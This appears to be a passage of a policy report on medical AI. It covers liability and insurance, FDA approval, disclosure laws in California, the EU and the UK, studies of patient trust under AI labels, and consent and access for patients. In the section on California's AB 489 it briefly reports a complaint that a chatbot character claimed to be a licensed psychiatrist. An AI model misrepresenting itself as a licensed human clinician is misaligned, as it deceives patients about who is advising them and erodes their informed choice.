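*The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI laboratories over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. He said that in most American states the health care provider is liable when something goes wrong with an AI tool. Hospitals are particularly worried about agents that act outside the hospitals' protected systems and expose patients' private information.

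The hospital and the developer can each argue that they have only partial control over the agent. The hospital chooses where to use it and what data it can reach, but can't inspect the model or stop the developer from changing it, except through a contract. The developer knows the model better but doesn't see how a particular ward uses it. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how their systems perform. If the two sides can't agree, a small clinic may have to accept the company's standard terms because it has little power to negotiate.

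Anderson sees a possible sign of change in Doctronic, which has obtained malpractice insurance for its work in Utah. He said the state was considering shared liability. Insurance makes it more likely that a company found liable can pay, though it does not determine who was at fault. The AMA wants the law to require AI companies to carry adequate insurance, which would be especially useful for start-ups that might otherwise go bankrupt after one large claim. An insurer can also refuse to cover a company with poor safeguards or charge it more, although it has few past claims to base a price on.

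Insurance that is enough for one physician can be too little for software, because the same fault can harm many patients. Suppose a company's policy pays at most $5 million a year, and a faulty update harms 50 patients, who each lose $300,000. Their claims total $15 million, so the policy covers only a third. Legislators who require insurance should set the minimum according to how many patients use the software. They should also check that the policy doesn't exclude errors by the AI itself.

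### Whether approval protects anyone from a claim

The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law protects manufacturers from many state-law claims over devices that have passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed claims over a device with an ordinary clearance. A company therefore can't expect the same protection if the FDA has only cleared its device, or if its software falls outside device regulation.

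In England, approval can help a company show that it took care, but it doesn't defeat a negligence claim. Under the EU's new directive, a court considers safety requirements when deciding whether a product is defective, and a breach of mandatory requirements can lead it to presume a defect. Compliance is a defence only if the legal requirement itself made the product defective. The maker in the cough case could not use that defence, because no rule required it to leave out the blood.

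Approval helps the clinic show that it chose the tool carefully, but not that it allowed enough time to use it. Whether approval helps the clinician depends largely on the intended use. She had a good reason to rely on the summary if the regulator approved it as a replacement for reading the transcript. But if the regulator approved it on the condition that a clinician also reads the transcript, the patient's lawyer can use the approval as evidence against her, and the clinic would also have to explain why it gave her only ten minutes.

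## What patients are told and whether they can refuse

The sixth premise of the argument for supervised use is that the patient knows about the AI and can refuse it. Courts and insurers deal with harm after it happens, but a patient can sometimes prevent it, for instance by repeating an important symptom to the clinician. She has more reason to do so if she knows software took her history.

### Being told, agreeing and having a choice

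Suppose the woman with the three-week cough calls a clinic. She can see a doctor today if she completes an AI interview first, or in three weeks if she declines.

Disclosure means that the clinic tells the patient an AI will ask the questions. Consent means that she agrees after also learning whether the doctor will read the whole conversation or only a summary, and whether anyone will notice if she reports an emergency. A real alternative means that she can refuse without waiting longer or getting worse care. This clinic can easily disclose the AI's role and get her consent, but it doesn't offer a real alternative.

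Most of the three-week gap between patients who accept the AI interview and those who refuse it comes from the clinic's booking rules. The clinic could reply that everyone used to wait three weeks, so the interview has only added an option. That is a good defence if the tool really creates the early appointments. But a doctor needs only a few minutes to take a history herself, and in the trial in two Chinese hospitals the chatbot saved specialists little more than a minute per patient. Saving that time can shorten the queue for everyone, but it doesn't explain why one patient should wait three weeks longer than another. The clinic could open today's appointments to both groups and give those who refuse a slightly longer one.

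### California's two laws

California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) requires clinics, hospitals and physicians' offices to disclose when they use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*.

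Each message must include clear instructions for reaching a human and a disclaimer that generative AI produced the message. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, stay visible throughout an online chat, and be spoken at the start and end of a phone call.

The woman would therefore see a notice during her AI interview, but the law doesn't require the clinic to ask for her consent or to offer her another way to be seen. Any appropriate employee may serve as her human contact, and the law sets no time limit for an answer, so a clinic could comply by displaying a phone number even if the line is always busy.

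Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The statute doesn't define a review or set a minimum time for one. A message drafted by a tool like g-AMIE would be exempt once a physician had read and authorised it, but the tool's replies during the earlier interview would be exempt only if a provider had reviewed them too.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption. A clinician who reads a draft and sends it adopts it as her own, as she would a letter typed by an assistant, and can answer for it. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to have someone read the drafts.

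But this reasoning assumes a careful review. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, more than a third of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. If a physician approves a message after ten seconds, the patient is in effect reading the AI's advice under the physician's name, without the notice or the instructions for contacting someone. The exemption is hard to justify when the review is that brief. California could keep it only for clinicians who record what they checked, or require every AI-drafted message to include one sentence about the AI's role.

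**Chatbots presented as clinicians.** The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) prohibits companies that develop or deploy an AI system from using terms, letters or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing its advice, care or assessments. The ban covers both the system's advertising and its behaviour. Each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation, and the relevant licensing board can seek a court order to stop it. The law has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Health Advice from Artificial Intelligence*.

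California's AB 489 would clearly apply to a chatbot like Emilie, the character that, according to the Pennsylvania complaint, claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. Using the name Dr. Hua for Synyi AI's virtual doctor might also violate the law in California. But AB 489 doesn't help a patient whose chatbot truthfully calls itself an AI and whose clinic gives her no other way to see a doctor soon.

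### Duties in the EU and the UK

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act places a similar duty on the maker, which must design an AI system that interacts directly with people so that they learn it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date. This duty would cover the woman's interview, but probably not a message that an AI drafted and her doctor sent, because she would be dealing with the doctor. The result for such a message would be similar in California.

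EU and UK data protection law requires a clinic to tell patients how it uses their information. It also restricts significant decisions that software makes alone, and in many cases gives people a right to human intervention. These limits rarely apply when a clinician decides on the care. But UK law, as amended in 2025, counts a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". That test is stricter than California's "read and reviewed", and a clinician who approves everything unread would hardly meet it.

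British doctors must also obtain informed consent to treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks and reasonable alternatives. The case concerned childbirth, and it is unclear whether a court would extend the duty to how a clinic takes a medical history.

### How a label changes the same message

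Researchers have tested disclosure by varying the stated author of medical messages. *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System in late 2023. Participants read replies to three invented messages, about a refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either physicians or GPT-3.5 had written each reply, and the researchers labelled it as human-written, labelled it as AI-written or left it unlabelled, regardless of its true author.

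Participants preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point satisfaction scale. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label and by 0.09 compared with no label. Most participants were satisfied in every case: 78% with the AI label, 82% with the human label and 81% without one. The seriousness of the topic did not significantly change the label's effect. Ratings were about the same with a human label and with none, which suggests that patients assume a human wrote the message unless they learn otherwise.

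Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) included a label for supervised AI in the two experiments reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. The experiments had 1,050 and 1,230 participants, who all read the same answers to four medical questions. The answers were attributed to a physician, an AI, or an AI working with a physician. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathic under both AI labels than under the physician label, though equally easy to understand. In the second experiment, which used a representative British sample, they were also less willing to follow it. These effects were fairly small, but mentioning a physician did not remove them. Clinics therefore can't assume that telling patients a doctor has checked the advice will restore the trust lost by mentioning AI.

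*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) compared the effects of the label and the text. Each of the 1,454 American participants read one reply to a question from a public medical forum and rated how much they trusted it, from 1 to 5.

| Actual author | Readers believed a physician wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 3.94 | 3.58 |
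| Physician | 3.12 | 2.76 |

Labelling a reply as a chatbot's lowered readers' trust by 0.36 points, whoever had written it, but ChatGPT's text scored 0.82 points higher than the physicians'. Readers therefore trusted openly labelled ChatGPT replies more than the physicians' own. The physicians were answering strangers on a forum, so a patient's regular doctor might do better.

The analysis excluded people who could not correctly name the stated author or who failed other checks. It included 978 participants who believed a physician had written the reply and only 476 who believed a chatbot had. If the groups started at similar sizes, many people probably missed or forgot the chatbot label, and patients might do the same if a clinic discloses AI use only in a line of small print.

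Disclosing AI use can also affect which doctor patients choose. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults fictional advertisements for family doctors. Willingness to book an appointment was 3.61 out of 5 when the advertisement didn't mention AI, 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration and 3.16 when the doctor used it for diagnosis. A clinic that voluntarily discloses its use of AI could therefore lose patients to one that doesn't. That is a good reason to make disclosure a legal duty, and *Is More Perceived Empathy Better?* also treats it as a matter of policy rather than etiquette.

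### Whether disclosure protects anyone

Opponents of disclosure can base a serious argument on these results. Labeling sound advice as AI-generated makes people trust it less and follow it less readily. Most patients can't check medical advice, so knowing that it came from an AI doesn't help them find errors. Disclosure would then lead some patients to ignore good advice without protecting anyone.

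The experiments support the first part of this argument better than the second. They measured satisfaction, trust and willingness to follow advice, but not whether a label helped people reject bad advice. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages contain bad advice, and a label lowers the share of patients who follow good advice from 90% to 85% and the share who follow bad advice from 90% to 70%. About 48 more patients would ignore good advice, and 10 fewer would follow bad advice. The label would do more good than harm only if following bad advice were more than about five times as harmful as ignoring good advice. Researchers could estimate the real percentages by adding errors to some messages in an experiment like Cavalier and colleagues'.

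Knowing about the AI may also help protect patients, even those without medical knowledge. If the woman knows that the doctor has only an AI's summary, she can ask whether it mentions the blood she coughed up. No trial seems to have measured how often patients do this.

Cavalier and colleagues defend disclosure mainly because patients have a right to information relevant to their care, including its source, and because hiding it would worsen the imbalance of power between patients and clinicians. This argument holds even if a label prevents no errors. A patient may want to decide whether to tell a company's software about her drinking or an abortion, and she can't make that decision if she believes she is writing to her doctor.

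Keeping the use of AI secret may not preserve trust for long either. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* describes an experiment in which participants found replies labelled as human less empathic the more they suspected that an AI had edited them. Once patients know that clinics use AI without saying so, they may doubt even messages that their doctors wrote themselves.

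The right to know is the stronger argument, especially since the measured downside of a label is small, but it doesn't settle what the label should say. Cavalier and colleagues asked 893 participants to rank five statements, and the most popular, which Duke is adopting, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". The statement is short and names someone responsible, but it is vague. A patient could think it means a spelling checker, when an LLM may have written the whole draft.

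Patients also care about how well the tool works. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 American adults to choose between pairs of imagined visits in which an AI diagnosed a rash. People were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present, and 11 points more likely if the FDA had approved the AI. They were 33 points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed specialists than if it did worse than a general practitioner. But a clinic that quoted only how well a model does by itself would mislead patients, even if the figure was correct, because people using the models in Bean and colleagues' experiment did much worse than the models alone.

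### What patients say they would accept

Surveys show that most people want their providers to tell them when AI is used in their care. Kikuchi (2026), in *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*, reports that 72% of American adults think this is extremely or very important. In a Sacred Heart University poll of 1,500 adults, 88% wanted disclosure and 83% wanted a right to opt out, according to TechTarget's *Consumers turn to AI to fill in healthcare experience gaps*. California's AB 3030 requires disclosure, with exceptions, but doesn't give patients a right to opt out.

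Attitudes to the AI itself depend on how the question is asked. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) found that 60% of adults would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports a West Health-Gallup survey in which 56% of respondents said they would be comfortable with AI making such decisions if their doctor could override them, but only 9% would accept them without a doctor's review. The West Health-Gallup question reminded people that the doctor could intervene, which probably explains much of the difference between the surveys. Its respondents may imagine a more thorough check than many services provide.

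Familiarity with AI has not clearly made people more willing to have it used in their care. SSRS's *Among those who use AI, half of Americans rely on AI* reports that the share of adults open to this fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026 in a poll for Ohio State University's medical centre.

None of these surveys seems to have covered AI interviews before a visit. The closest evidence from patients' actual choices comes from Alan, where 28% of the patients offered the chatbot Mo did not accept it, even though the alternative was waiting for a physician.

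### Who is left out

A patient may be willing to use the tool but unable to. She may read little English, own no suitable device, or not be confident enough online to describe her symptoms in a chat. The Boston study excluded some of these people by requiring a computer and English as the patient's primary language. Surveys of acceptance have similar gaps. Bracic and colleagues' participants all spoke English and had internet access, and SSRS conducted its poll only in English.

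AI could help some patients with limited English, because an LLM can interview them in their own language. In Pew Research Center's survey, 78% of adults were open to AI translation, though most of them wanted a human to do a final review. But a doctor who reads only English can't check an English summary against what the patient wrote in Vietnamese. The doctor couldn't use the original transcript to find a mistranslated drug name, for example, so the clinic needs an interpreter for at least part of the check. AB 3030 also doesn't specify the language of the disclaimer, so patients could receive one they can't read.

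Relatives can help a patient use a device, but she may not mention sexual symptoms or violence at home if her son is typing her answers. She has more privacy if the clinic can spare a staff member to help her with a tablet in the waiting room.

Willingness also varies with income. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) shows that 43% of upper-income adults would be comfortable with a doctor who used AI for diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of lower-income adults. Lack of confidence with technology can't fully explain this, since adults under 30 were the least comfortable age group. If poorer patients refuse AI interviews more often, a clinic that makes patients who refuse wait three weeks will give more of its early appointments to wealthier patients.

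Offering patients a real alternative to the AI interview need not take much staff time. Suppose a clinic has 40 visits a day and 28% of patients decline the interview, as at Alan. A nurse could take those 11 patients' histories by phone or in person, at ten minutes each, in a little under two hours. The clinic could then offer them the same appointments as everyone else, without asking why they can't or won't use the tool.
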